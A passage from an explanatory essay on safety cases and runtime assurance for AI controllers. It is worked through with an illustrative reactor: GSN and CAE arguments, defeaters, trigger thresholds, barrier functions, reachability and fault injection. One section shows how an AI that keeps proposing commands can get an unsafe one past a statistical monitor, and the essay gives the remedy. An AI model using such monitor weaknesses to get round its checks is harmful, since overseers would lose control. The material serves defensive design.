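The letters *p* and *d* are placeholders, which GSN marks with a small triangle. The engineers must eventually choose values whose product is at most one in 100,000. G6 has no solution yet, so it would carry a hollow diamond, the symbol for an undeveloped goal. Winther and Fredriksen add this goal when an owner puts AI into a plant that already has an independent safety function. G5 limits how often the network may need the trip.

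A1 shows how assumptions pass between organisations. Suppose the valve supplier's own assurance case claims that the valve will admit enough water as long as the pressure stays above two bar. The supplier cannot guarantee the pressure, so the people who run the water supply have to support the assumption about pressure in their part of the case. Adler and Klaes describe modular cases like this, as well as assumptions that no other component can meet. In their example, an infrared camera is used to detect workers on the assumption that body heat is visible through whatever they wear, so the site may need a rule about clothing.

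SCSC warns that a GSN diagram only documents an argument and does not make it true. The arrows below G1 record the authors' assertion that G2 to G6 together establish G1, and a reader may disagree.

### Claims, Arguments, Evidence

CAE has symbols only for claims, arguments and evidence. As Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues explain in *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance* (2019), an assumption is a claim asserted without justification, so it needs no symbol of its own. Context has no symbol either, and safety case writers put it in the claims or the accompanying text.

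The notations differ most in how they treat the step from one level to the next. A GSN strategy is a comment on that step. SCSC compares it to a note between two lines of algebra, such as "divide both sides by *y*", which helps the reader follow the working but is not part of it. In CAE, the step is an element that itself needs support. Each argument is one of five types, or blocks, that researchers identified by studying real safety cases:

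- Decomposition splits a claim into parts.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent one.
- Concretion gives a vague claim a precise meaning.
- Calculation or proof derives a value in the claim.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to evidence that supports it directly.

A side claim then says why the step is valid. The reactor's argument in CAE might start like this.

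- Claim: The reactor is adequately safe from overheating.
  - Argument (concretion): "Adequately safe" means that the contents exceed 220 °C less than once in 100,000 years.
    - Side claim: The contents do not decompose below 220 °C, and this frequency is acceptable for the site.
  - Claim: The contents exceed 220 °C less than once in 100,000 years.
    - Argument (calculation): The contents exceed 220 °C only if the trip faces a demand and fails, which happens at most *d* × *p* times a year.
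      - Side claim: No part of the contents can reach 220 °C unless the trip's sensor reaches 200 °C in time for the trip to act.
    - Subclaims: The statements in G2 to G6, with the same evidence.

The side claim about the sensor exposes a gap. If the stirrer stops, the contents next to the heater could reach 220 °C while the sensor, on the far side of the vessel, still reads 190 °C. The GSN version has the same gap. Another goal or an assumption could cover it, but someone could draw a complete GSN diagram without noticing the gap. CAE users can also miss such a gap if they leave out side claims. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of CAE templates at the London firm Adelard for Britain's defence laboratory Dstl, say that they often omit side claims to keep outlines short, but that a real case would have to state and justify them.

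### The argument without a trip

If the reactor has no trip, Winther and Fredriksen's three claims replace most of the argument above. In CAE, they become subclaims of the same top claim.

- Claim: The contents exceed 220 °C less than once in 100,000 years.
  - Argument (decomposition): If the network overheats the reactor, the monitor has to notice and the old controller has to recover, and nothing may disable them.
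    - Side claim: The old controller can recover from every state in which the monitor might hand over.
  - Detection: The monitor detects that the temperature has left its defined bounds and hands over before the reactor becomes unsafe.
    - Evidence: Tests and analysis of the monitor's response time.
  - Recovery: The old controller, once it has control, keeps the contents below 220 °C.
    - Evidence: Tests that start from the worst handover states.
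  - Non-interference: Neither the network nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.
    - Evidence: Analysis of everything the three share.

In GSN, the three subclaims would be goals under one strategy, and the side claim could be a fourth goal. The argument must include the side claim somewhere because the detection and recovery claims have to use the same boundary. If a monitor hands over at 215 °C with the heater at full power, it satisfies the detection claim because the reactor is not yet unsafe, but no controller can recover from above 212 °C at that power. Without the side claim, two teams could each complete their own branch of the diagram with good evidence even though the vessel could still burst.

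The detection claim has to hold whatever the network sends, so supporting it also requires showing that no malformed command can crash the monitor. The non-interference claim does not cover this, because it protects only the old controller. Since the top claim is stated as a frequency, the subclaims eventually need numbers too, such as how often the monitor may miss a rise.

The table lists what each claim says about the AI component.

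| Claim | Reactor | What it says about the network |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor registers 200 °C promptly | With trip | Nothing |
| Acting at 200 °C keeps the peak below 220 °C | With trip | Nothing, but it must hold at full power |
| The trip fails on at most a fraction *p* of demands | With trip | Nothing |
| The trip faces at most *d* demands a year | With trip | Operators disconnect it if it causes too many |
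| Neither the network nor the monitor can impair the trip | With trip | It has no means of impairing the trip |
| Detection | Without trip | Nothing, but it must hold for any command |
| Recovery | Without trip | Nothing, but it must hold for any state in which the monitor hands over |
| Non-interference | Without trip | It has no means of making the old controller fail |

Claims that mention the network are about wiring, shared computers or an operating rule, which engineers can inspect. But a claim about any command the network might give includes commands that no one has seen it give, so a record of the network's past behaviour cannot support that claim.

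### Templates and what each covers

Few teams need to write a safety argument from scratch. They can start with an assurance case pattern, which is an argument with placeholders for the details of their own system. According to Odu and colleagues, these patterns come from earlier successful cases. Several collections of patterns now cover AI, but they differ in how much a team must claim about the AI itself.

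The monitor template by Bloomfield and colleagues at Adelard is the closest to the reactor's architecture. It belongs to a set that also covers safety requirements, hazard analysis, learned sensors and changes over time. The template has one claim for a learned sensor, one for the guards that monitor it and one for the recovery action, plus a side claim that the three together make the system safe. The guards can check whether the sensor can handle the environment, whether the sensor's own state suggests a problem, and whether its inputs and outputs stay within bounds. The template restricts machine learning to the sensor because the guards need more assurance than the sensor, and learned guards might be impossible to verify.

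The template still includes a claim about the sensor, because a vehicle that has to recognise pedestrians gets some of its safety from recognising them. Bloomfield and colleagues considered only modest claims plausible for the technology of the time, for example that a tracking system identifies 80 per cent of the pedestrians who are visible for at least a second. A team that used the template for the reactor could delete the claim about the learned component and rewrite the side claim as a claim that the guards and the recovery action are sufficient on their own. If the team could not rewrite the side claim this way, it would learn that its safety case relied on the AI.

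AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, is a method for building the safety argument for the learned component. Its six stages run from the component's safety requirements through its data, training and testing to deployment. SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), also from York, is a method for building the argument for the whole autonomous system. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives SACE's top goal as showing that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The argument covers operation both inside and outside the system's defined operating context. To support it, the team identifies hazardous scenarios and derives safety requirements that deal with them. Redundancy, monitoring and human oversight belong at the system level, so most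 of the reactor's argument would too.

A wildfire detector on a satellite shows how the two methods fit together. A neural network looks for fires in the satellite's images and alerts the emergency services. The requirements in Habli and colleagues' account include identifying 95 per cent of the active fires that the instrument captures, locating each within 200 metres, and raising no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month. A SACE argument derives requirements like these from the hazards of a missed fire and a false alert. Since the network does the detecting, an AMLAS argument then has to show that the network is accurate enough. For the reactor, the requirements fall on the trip, so the safety case does not need an AMLAS argument.

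The BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") puts SACE and AMLAS into a larger structure. An ethical argument at the top covers who benefits from the system, who bears its risks and how it affects people's autonomy. The system's safety argument sits below it, along with separate modules for AI models, either trained for one purpose or general-purpose. Habli and colleagues discuss a drone whose flight-stabilisation AI might command sudden changes of direction, and suggest that a monitor which constrains those commands could make the requirements on the AI's module less demanding. The drone's module would still have to support some safety claims, whereas the reactor's supports none. The ethical argument would still apply to the reactor, for instance if the owner kept the savings from shorter batches while the operators bore any added risk.

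In *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present reusable safety case templates for generative and frontier AI. They sort claims, arguments and evidence into types and combine them into patterns for recurring difficulties, such as evaluation without known correct answers and frequent model updates. Their case study is a system that evaluates tenders for a government. They argue that a classical safety case is insufficient on its own for modern AI, because developers discover a model's capabilities only after training and a supplier can update it without the user's control. These objections are serious for an argument that depends on the model's behaviour, but the reactor's argument mostly avoids them because it treats the network as a black box. A new version of the network could still place more demands on the trip.

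*Assurance 2.0* is a method for building and challenging an argument about any system, and Adelard's templates draw on it. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists its building blocks: claims, evidence, arguments, side claims, defeaters and "theories", which are templates for parts of a case. A company with twenty similar reactors could write the argument for its trips once, as a theory, and reuse it with each reactor's measurements.

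| Method | Subject of the argument | Does it include a claim about the AI's own performance? |
|---|---|---|
| Adelard's monitor template | A learned sensor, its guards and a recovery action | Yes |
| AMLAS | The learned component | Yes, this is its purpose |
| SACE | The whole autonomous system | Where the system's safety requirements fall on the AI |
| BIG argument | Ethics, the system and its AI models | Yes, in modules for the models |
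| Templates by Lee and colleagues | Generative and frontier AI systems | Yes |
| *Assurance 2.0* | Any system | Only if the team's argument needs one |

For a safety case that does not rely on assurance of the AI, the most useful approach is probably to combine the structure of SACE, Adelard's monitor template without its claim about the learned component, and the practice of challenging the argument from *Assurance 2.0*.

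### Defeaters

A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim, or the step that leads to it, might be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument establishes it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends searching for defeaters as systematically as for hazards, and documenting both the defeaters and the answers to them in the safety case.

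Suppose a reviewer checks G2, the goal that the trip's sensor registers 200 °C promptly, against the calibration records that support it. Technicians calibrated the sensor in baths at steady temperatures, so the records show that it eventually reads the right value, but not how soon. The reviewer writes an undercutting defeater: "Deposits around the sensor may delay its reading, and the calibration would not reveal this."

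The team then works out how much delay the reactor can tolerate. At full power the contents warm by 0.5 °C a second, so if the sensor is *L* seconds late, the contents are at 200 + 0.5*L* °C when the trip acts. The heat stored in the walls adds another 8 °C. Ignoring any help from the cooling, the peak stays below 220 °C if

200 + 0.5*L* + 8 < 220,

which means that *L* must be less than 24 seconds. To measure the delay, the team fills the vessel with a harmless liquid, heats it at full power and compares the trip's sensor with a fast thermometer beside it.

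*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes two outcomes of such an investigation. The evidence may refute the defeater, and the team can drop it, or the evidence may sustain it, and the team has to change the argument or the system. If the delay is 30 seconds, the trip acts at 215 °C and the temperature peaks at 223 °C. The doubt about the evidence then becomes a reason to believe the trip does not protect the vessel. The team could move the sensor, or lower the trip's setting to below 197 °C and accept more interrupted batches.

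If the delay is only six seconds, the peak is 211 °C and the sensor is good enough for now. But the delay increases as deposits grow, so the team also replaces the vague word "promptly" in G2 with a maximum delay of 12 seconds, which keeps the peak at 214 °C or below. One new solution refers to the heating test, and another refers to a maintenance rule that requires technicians to measure the delay every six months and clean the sensor well before the delay reaches 12 seconds.

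Version 3 of the GSN standard has symbols for this exchange. The reviewer's objection becomes a goal, and a special arrow shows which part of the argument it challenges. If the objection succeeds, the authors mark that part as defeated. They can also challenge the objection, as they do here with the heating test. A later reader can then see why the argument has a 12-second limit, which would otherwise look arbitrary.

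*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the rationale for each defeater, the assumptions behind its assessment, how severe its effect could be and, if the team dismisses it, why. In this example, the team assumes that deposits will grow no faster than in the past, when the old controller kept the contents near 180 °C. A network that holds the contents at 188 °C for hours might foul the sensor sooner. The AI can therefore degrade the sensor even though the claim about it doesn't mention the AI. If the assumption is written down, someone who reviews the case after the upgrade has a reason to shorten the inspection interval.

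Adelard's templates include a list of defeaters for monitors, which came from workshops with specialists in defence and autonomous systems. For example, a guard may respond too slowly, or be so sensitive that its interventions make the wider system unsafe. The sensor and its guard may depend on the same satellite navigation signal, or perform poorly in the same situations. Tests may not cover the whole region in which the monitor has to work. Suggested remedies include more evidence, a simpler design, a narrower claim and a different kind of argument, such as one about how rarely a guard fails rather than one that it is always correct.

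*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* treats a case as incomplete until the team has dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Nobody can list every reason why an argument might be wrong, so the standard can apply only to the defeaters that the team and its reviewers have found, and much depends on how hard they looked.

### Do safety cases persuade their own authors?

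Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957, and other British industries followed after accidents of their own. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases, but they accept that industries adopt them because the approach looks sensible, not because anyone has conclusively shown that it works. They also report critics' complaint that there is little robust evidence that safety cases are an effective way to regulate.

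They also acknowledge that a safety case can turn into paperwork that does little for safety, a danger highlighted by the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006. They reply that a safety case should be a continuing way to think about and manage safety, and that the approach degenerates when an organisation produces the document without the mindset. This is plausible but difficult to test, because anyone can explain a failed safety case afterwards by saying that the organisation had the wrong mindset.

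A related criticism is that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information in a way that supports what one already believes. *Assurance 2.0* concedes that this concern is natural, since the people who write a case set out to support the system. The reactor's engineers, for example, have spent a year on the upgrade and want to switch it on. They will probably look for evidence that the trip works and stop when they have enough to fill the diagram.

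Outside reviewers are one defence, but they tend to be involved only occasionally, and mostly near the end. *Assurance 2.0* therefore recommends looking for defeaters at every step. It also recommends measuring how well evidence supports a claim compared with the opposite claim. Suppose the trip has passed twelve monthly tests. The probability of twelve passes in a row is about 99.9 per cent if the trip fails once in 10,000 demands, and still about 89 per cent if it fails once in 100. The tests therefore barely distinguish an excellent trip from a mediocre one.

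A more thorough exercise is to write a countercase, an assurance case for the negation of the top claim. Someone on the reactor's team would try to show that the contents will exceed 220 °C more often than once in 100,000 years. That person might notice a gap that the engineers who collected the test results had no reason to look for. Every test of the cooling valve takes place just after the maintenance visit that frees it, so nobody knows whether it would open in the weeks before a visit.

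These methods can also become a formality. *Defeater Cards* warns of superficial arguments, "confidence-inflating" defeaters and numerical measures of confidence that people can manipulate to look rigorous. For example, a team could list many weak objections, refute them all and present the case as well tested. Recording why each defeater mattered and why the team dismissed it makes this easier to detect, but only if someone independent reads the record. *Assurance 2.0* also warns that excessive caution produces long cases full of evidence included "just in case" and can lead to the rejection of good systems.

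The replies are reasonable, but they are mostly arguments about how a good process should work, not evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. The reactor's case is easier to defend than many because a sceptic can check some of its claims without trusting the people who wrote it. A reviewer who doubts G3 can ask for a test with a harmless liquid, run the heater at full power until the trip acts, and read the peak temperature from an independent thermometer.

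## What evidence do the monitor and the fallback need?

A reviewer can check a trip by heating the vessel until the trip acts. A monitor with a fallback is harder to check, because the pair has to work from every state the AI might put the system in. Nagarajan and colleagues say that the parts that limit the AI need the same level of assurance that the AI's function would have required. If a wrong command could kill someone, engineers have to build the monitor, switch and fallback to the level of assurance required for life-critical functions.

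Suppose the owner has a second reactor, again with illustrative numbers. It is heated by steam through a valve that a neural network controls. The contents normally stay near 165 °C, and the safe limit is 200 °C. This reactor has no trip. If the temperature gets too high, a monitor switches control of the valve to the old controller, which closes it. The safety case needs evidence for every part of this sequence, starting with the thermometer.

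### Inputs the monitor can trust

A range check catches a broken wire, which produces an impossible reading, but misses a thermometer stuck at 166 °C, an ordinary temperature for this reactor. The monitor can catch the stuck thermometer by comparing its reading with a second thermometer or with the position of the steam valve. If the valve has been wide open for ten seconds and the reading has not moved, something is wrong. ASTM also requires the part that checks the inputs to report the accuracy, delay and update rate of the data it passes on. The engineers need these figures to set the trigger threshold.

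Designers also have to decide how the system should respond when a sensor fails. Hobbs and colleagues describe the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which pulls F-16 fighter jets out of dives. It must not act if a part it depends on has failed, because with a faulty navigation unit it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot is usually still flying, so doing nothing is safer. In the reactor, doing nothing would leave an unassured network in control, so the safer response to a failed thermometer is to close the steam valve.

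Sometimes the readings are too ambiguous for any monitor. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft paper, give a theorem about this. Take two states that require different decisions, such as 165 °C, where the network may keep heating, and 195 °C, where it may not. Let δ measure how well the readings distinguish the two states, from 0 if the readings look the same to 1 if they never overlap. Let α be the chance that the monitor allows heating in the dangerous state, and β the chance that it blocks heating in the safe one. Then

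α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If deposits on the thermometer reduce δ to 0.1, a monitor that allows harmful heating only 1 per cent of the time must block harmless heating at least 89 per cent of the time. Better software cannot change this limit, so the owner has to clean the thermometer or install another one.

### Detection

Detecting a high temperature takes one comparison, but some hazards depend on quantities that no sensor measures. Zheng and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot check every property engineers verified at design time, because some depend on hidden physical states or future behaviour and others take too long to calculate. In the reactor, the amount of unreacted material matters, but no sensor measures it. Engineers might estimate it from how much raw material went in and how much heat came out. They would then need evidence that the estimate always reaches its alarm level before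 the real quantity becomes dangerous.

Evidence that a monitor rarely raises false alarms does not show that it detects failures. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) discusses a failure detector for robots with a statistical limit on how often it raises an alarm during a run that would have succeeded. The limit depends on future runs resembling those used for calibration. A detector that never raised an alarm would also meet the limit, so meeting it does not guarantee that the detector catches failures. Nor does it guarantee that the intervention is safe.

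Bloomfield and colleagues would match the evidence to the kind of monitor. Bench tests are easier to rely on when the monitor checks a clear boundary, such as a temperature limit. A statistical monitor, such as one that measures how far a camera image differs from the AI's training data, also needs trials and simulations, probably with more varied data than the developers used to validate the AI. Some statistical methods come with mathematical proofs, but engineers must still show that the proofs' assumptions hold for their system.

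A monitor that checks commands has a further weakness if the AI can try again after a rejection. Suppose a statistical test wrongly accepts an unsafe command 5 per cent of the time, and the AI proposes one unsafe command after another until the test accepts one. Wan and colleagues calculate that, if the errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe command gets through in ten attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 ≈ 0.40,

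and that it rises to 0.92 in 50 attempts. The AI needs no hostile intent for this to happen, because many planners routinely generate several options and use one that passes.

Their remedy is for the monitor to work out the whole set of safe commands before it considers any proposal. The chance that this set contains an unsafe command then limits the risk, however many commands the AI proposes. In the reactor, the monitor would calculate the largest safe valve opening from its own temperature reading and allow nothing above it.

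The total risk over a longer period is at most the sum of the risks at each step, plus the risk that the design-time argument for the fallback is wrong. With one check a second, a year has about 32 million steps, so a limit of one in 100,000 a year would allow each step a risk of about 3 in 10 trillion, which no test could confirm. However, a fixed calculation adds no random errors of its own, so engineers can instead set one limit, for the whole year, on the chance that the true temperature ever falls outside the thermometer's stated error range.

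### Time to act

ASTM requires designers to account for every delay between the sensor's input and the end of the recovery. For the steam-heated reactor, the delays before the heating stops might be:

- up to 1 second until the monitor takes its next reading
- 1.5 seconds for the thermometer to catch up with the contents
- 0.5 seconds for the monitor to decide and operate the switch
- 2.5 seconds for the steam valve to close

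These add up to 5.5 seconds. With the valve fully open, steam heats the contents by at most 2 °C a second, so they could warm by 11 °C in that time. After the valve closes, the hot metal and the steam left around the vessel add up to 6 °C more. The thermometer may also read up to 2 °C too low. The highest trigger threshold that respects the safe limit is therefore

200 − (2 × 5.5) − 6 − 2 = 181 °C.

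The calculation is slightly cautious because it assumes full heating while the valve closes. Even so, a monitor that acts at 181 °C lets the temperature reach exactly 200 °C in the worst case. The monitor has to act earlier to keep the temperature below the limit, and ASTM advises designers to include a safety margin. A threshold of 178 °C would leave a margin of 3 °C, enough for another 1.5 seconds of delay.

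Each figure needs its own evidence. The maximum heating rate should come from a test with the valve fully open, the steam at its highest pressure and the smallest batch the owner will make, because a small batch heats fastest. The valve deserves particular attention because every extra second it takes to close adds 2 °C. Sticking for five seconds would add 10 °C, and the peak could then reach 207 °C even with the threshold at 178 °C. Halving the thermometer's error would add only 1 °C of margin.

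The calculation must use the maximum heating rate rather than the current one, because the network may open the valve fully just after the monitor takes its reading. A handover at 181 °C may therefore look premature when the contents are warming by only 0.2 °C a second. Conventional equipment could justify a lower maximum rate. If an assured limiter kept the valve no more than half open above 170 °C, so that heating could not exceed 1 °C a second, the same formula would allow a threshold of 186.5 °C.

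### Ability to recover

The threshold calculation assumes that the temperature stops rising soon after the valve closes. The engineers have to show that this holds for every state in which the monitor might hand over to the fallback. They can test the worst states they can think of, but temperature, fill level and reaction stage can combine in too many ways to test them all. Mathematical methods can cover many of these combinations at once.

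Hobbs and colleagues describe a simple approach in which an onboard computer repeatedly simulates the fallback from the current state. The system may continue under the AI's control only if the simulated recovery stays within the safe limit and ends in a state that is known to remain safe. That state might be standing still in a safe place for a ground vehicle, flying in a circle clear of obstacles for an aeroplane, or having the valve closed and the reaction finished for the reactor. The method needs an accurate model of the recovery, and its predictions become more sensitive to errors the further ahead they extend. The computer also checks only a finite number of moments along the path, so it could miss a brief violation between them.

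#### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis follows a whole set of possible states instead of a single path. The threshold calculation for the reactor is a small example:

1. The monitor reads 181 °C. Since the thermometer may be wrong by 2 °C in either direction, the contents are between 179 and 183 °C.
2. During the next 5.5 seconds the valve may be anywhere between shut and fully open. Ignoring heat losses, the contents end up between 179 and 194 °C.
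3. The residual heat adds between 0 and 6 °C, so the contents are between 179 and 200 °C.

No temperature in the final set is above the limit, so the fallback works from this reading, but only narrowly. If the monitor reads 182 °C, the set extends to 201 °C and the check fails. Engineers can do these calculations in advance to map the states the fallback can recover from. A fast enough computer can also repeat them during operation.

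With several variables, the set becomes a complicated shape in several dimensions. Software usually encloses it completely in a simpler shape, such as a box. Each box includes some states that the system cannot reach, and the next step starts from the whole box, so the excess accumulates. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. If each step makes the set 2 per cent wider than necessary, after 60 steps it is more than three times as wide as necessary. The result is still safe to use, but the monitor may hand over long before this is necessary.

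#### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns the same concern into a limit on each command. For the reactor, engineers start with a function *h* that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. To leave room for the 6 °C of residual heat, and ignoring delays and measurement errors for now, they can use

*h* = 194 − *T*,

where *T* is the temperature in °C. Hobbs and colleagues cite Nagumo's theorem, which says, under some technical conditions, that a system starting in the safe set stays there if *h* never decreases at the boundary itself. A filter that waited for the boundary would have to slam the valve shut at the last moment. The barrier condition therefore also limits how fast the system may approach the boundary:

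d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*.

The gap *h* may shrink no faster than γ times its current size, so it never reaches zero. If γ is 0.1 per second, the limit is a tenth of the gap's current size per second.

The engineers then need a model of how the command affects *h*. If the valve opening *u* runs from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open), the steam heats the contents by 2*u* °C a second, so d*h*/d*t* = −2*u*. Putting this into the barrier condition gives

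*u* ≤ (194 − *T*) / 20.

The network may open the valve fully at 174 °C or below and halfway at 184 °C, and it must keep the valve shut at 194 °C. In a system with several actuators, the computer has to solve a small optimisation problem each cycle to find the permitted command closest to the AI's.

The condition is useful only if the equipment can satisfy it. Suppose a new recipe gives off enough heat to warm the contents by 0.3 °C a second even with the steam off. The limit becomes

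*u* ≤ (191 − *T*) / 20.

Above 191 °C this is negative, but the valve cannot close any further than fully shut. The reaction alone will then heat the contents from 191 to 194 °C in ten seconds, and the filter cannot prevent it. The engineers would have to add active cooling or choose a smaller safe set, and show that for every state in that set, some available command satisfies the condition. Delays also cause errors. If the valve has been fully open and the filter's information is 5.5 seconds old, the contents may be 11 °C hotter than the temperature used in the formula.

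#### What the methods assume

| Method | Model of the plant | Disturbances | Actuator limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation of the fallback | Predicts the whole recovery accurately | None, unless engineers also calculate a band around the predicted path | The fallback uses only commands that the equipment can carry out |
| Reachability analysis | Has known bounds on its errors | Always stay within a stated range | Commands and response times stay within stated ranges |
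| Control barrier function | Correctly predicts how each command changes *h* | None in the basic form, or no larger than a stated size in more robust forms | At every point in the safe set, some available command satisfies the condition |

A proof by any of these methods therefore has to come with evidence that the model matches the plant.

The sources disagree about which method works best in practice. Hobbs and colleagues say that barrier filters change commands smoothly and so eliminate the chattering that can occur with Simplex. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering among the problems of barrier filters, as well as the computation needed to solve the optimisation problem in real time. It also lists heavy computation and the wrapping effect as problems of reachability analysis, and favours Simplex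 for systems with little computing power and tight deadlines. Its own method extends Simplex, so its comparison is not neutral. A formula that is mathematically smooth can still make a valve jump if the computer doesn't run it often enough, and the engineers should test this on the actual equipment.

### Safe switching

A fallback that can recover the system may still fail at the moment of handover. Many controllers keep a running total of past errors and use it to correct steady deviations. Suppose the old controller is on standby, still aiming for 165 °C, while the network holds the contents at 160 °C for an hour. The old controller's running total keeps growing and raises its steam command, but the switch blocks that command from reaching the valve. When the monitor hands over at 178 °C, the accumulated total may keep the valve open for some time, a problem control engineers call windup.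 The usual remedy is to make the standby controller follow the actual valve position. The evidence should include handovers after long periods on standby.

Chattering can also wear out the equipment that the fallback depends on. If the two controllers alternate so that the steam valve closes and reopens every four seconds, the valve makes 900 cycles an hour. A valve built for 100,000 cycles would wear out in less than five days, and might well start to close more slowly before that, which would make the 2.5 seconds in the threshold calculation wrong.

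Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways of returning control to the AI. An unlatched system returns it as soon as the trigger condition clears, which can make control switch rapidly back and forth (chattering). A latched system keeps the fallback in control until it meets a separate release condition, such as a fixed time, a particular state or an operator's approval. For the reactor, the engineers could require the temperature to stay below 170 °C for five minutes. They would also need to show that the old controller can safely run the reactor for that long, including any stage of the recipe that begins in the meantime.

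### Interventions that cause harm

A safeguard can cause an accident by acting when it should not. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second mistakes a plastic bag for an obstacle and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. A driver following 25 metres behind at the same speed reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes just as hard. By then the gap has shrunk to 16 metres and the car in front is 12 metres per second slower. The cars collide about 1.3 seconds later, at a relative speed of 12 metres per second.

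Even a very accurate monitor can intervene too often if it makes many checks. Suppose it checks the road ten times a second and wrongly detects an obstacle once in a million checks. If the checks are independent, the car will brake unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving. If the car really needs emergency braking once every 10,000 hours, there will be about 360 false interventions for each real one.

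According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. For example, the system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling. To decide how late it should act, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they became uncomfortable. From the results, the designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before it was too late to avoid the ground. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

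The acceptable balance depends on how much harm an unnecessary intervention can do. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, which should almost never fail to detect a person but can reopen unnecessarily without much harm. For the reactor, most false alarms waste only a batch. But if the contents thicken as they cool, an unnecessary shutdown might stop the stirrer and let hot spots form when heating resumes. The hazard analysis should therefore cover closing the valve at every stage of the recipe, as well as failing to close it.

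Engineers can estimate the false alarm rate by letting the monitor run for several months without authority over the valve, while the old controller runs the plant. They can then examine every alarm the monitor would have raised. This record gives little evidence of how often the new network will approach the threshold, so they should keep counting false alarms after the upgrade.

If alarms are frequent, the owner may want to raise the threshold. *Who Improves the Robot?* warns that raising a threshold merely to reduce interventions can conceal declining safety. If someone moves the reactor's threshold from 178 to 183 °C to save batches, the worst-case peak rises to 202 °C, although the plant will seem to run better. Measuring only how often a system crosses the safe limit can also mislead, because a system that is always stopping would look excellent. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore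 recommends that evaluations report delays, false alarms, margins, task success and recovery success.

### Fault injection and testing

A monitor may run for years without meeting a real emergency, so engineers have to create the trouble it is meant to deal with. In fault injection, they deliberately introduce faults and observe the response. For the reactor, they might:

- replace the network with a program that opens the valve fully at the worst moment
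- freeze the thermometer's reading, or make it drift by a degree an hour
- send the monitor a malformed number, or far too many messages
- stop the monitor's program while the network is in control
- make the steam valve close slowly, or only halfway

Before testing each fault, the engineers write down what should happen. They then record the time taken and the peak temperature. A program that produces the worst possible outputs is a better test than the real network, which may never produce them during the trial. The results also do not depend on which version of the network the owner installs.

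Bloomfield and colleagues compare several test settings. A complete simulation is cheap and repeatable and can include accidents, but its sensor data may be unrealistic. Running the real equipment against a simulated environment tests the hardware, though some inputs are still artificial. Controlled physical trials provide real data but are harder to repeat. Real operation allows the least control and poses the greatest risk to other people. The reactor's engineers could start by connecting the real monitor, switch and valve to a simulated vessel, and then test them on the actual vessel filled with a harmless liquid.

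The number of tests limits what they can show. If the valve closes within 2.5 seconds in all 300 realistic tests, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it takes longer in at most 1 per cent of closures. Zheng and colleagues stress that a threshold calibrated by testing is still empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee, even when it is used in a formally verified monitor. Tests on a new valve also give little evidence about one that has spent five years in hot steam.

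A fallback that seldom acts can break without anyone noticing. Suppose it develops a hidden fault once in ten years on average. If technicians test it once a year, a fault stays hidden for about six months on average, so the chance that the fallback is broken on any given day is about 5 per cent. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4 per cent. Letting the old controller run an ordinary batch now and then helps, but this tests only its routine work. The technicians also need to rehearse a handover from a high temperature, which they can do fairly safely by temporarily restricting the steam supply.

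Sources differ on what needs retesting after a change. Hobbs and colleagues say that engineers need not repeat the safety verification when only the AI changes. Wan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the limit on risk stays the same even if someone replaces the AI during operation. *Who Improves the Robot?* says that a change to the AI, monitor or fallback requires joint checks of detection errors, delays and the ability to recover. These claims are compatible if engineers know which evidence was produced by assuming the worst possible AI. The 181 °C calculation was, so it still holds with a new network. The false alarm record and the inspection schedule for deposits on the thermometer were not, so they may need updating.

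### Coverage and how to enforce it

Evidence about detection and recovery always applies to particular conditions, such as certain temperatures, batch sizes and recipes. ASTM combines these conditions into a single definition of coverage. Let *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on be the sets of conditions in which each monitor can detect trouble, and *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on the sets in which each fallback can keep the system safe. Then

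coverage = (*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ …).

The symbol ∪ joins sets, and ∩ keeps only what two sets have in common. A condition therefore counts as covered if at least one monitor and at least one fallback work under it.

On its own, the formula can count a condition as covered even though the safeguard would fail. Suppose the reactor's owner starts using the recipe that gives off heat, and adds a second fallback that floods the vessel with cold solvent. A temperature monitor closes the steam valve, and a pressure monitor releases the solvent. Now suppose the reaction is producing its own heat in the middle of a batch, and the vessel is half empty, which leaves so much room for gas that the pressure monitor responds too late. The formula counts this condition as covered because the temperature monitor detects the problem and the solvent would solve it. But the temperature monitor only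 closes the steam valve, which does not stop the reaction.

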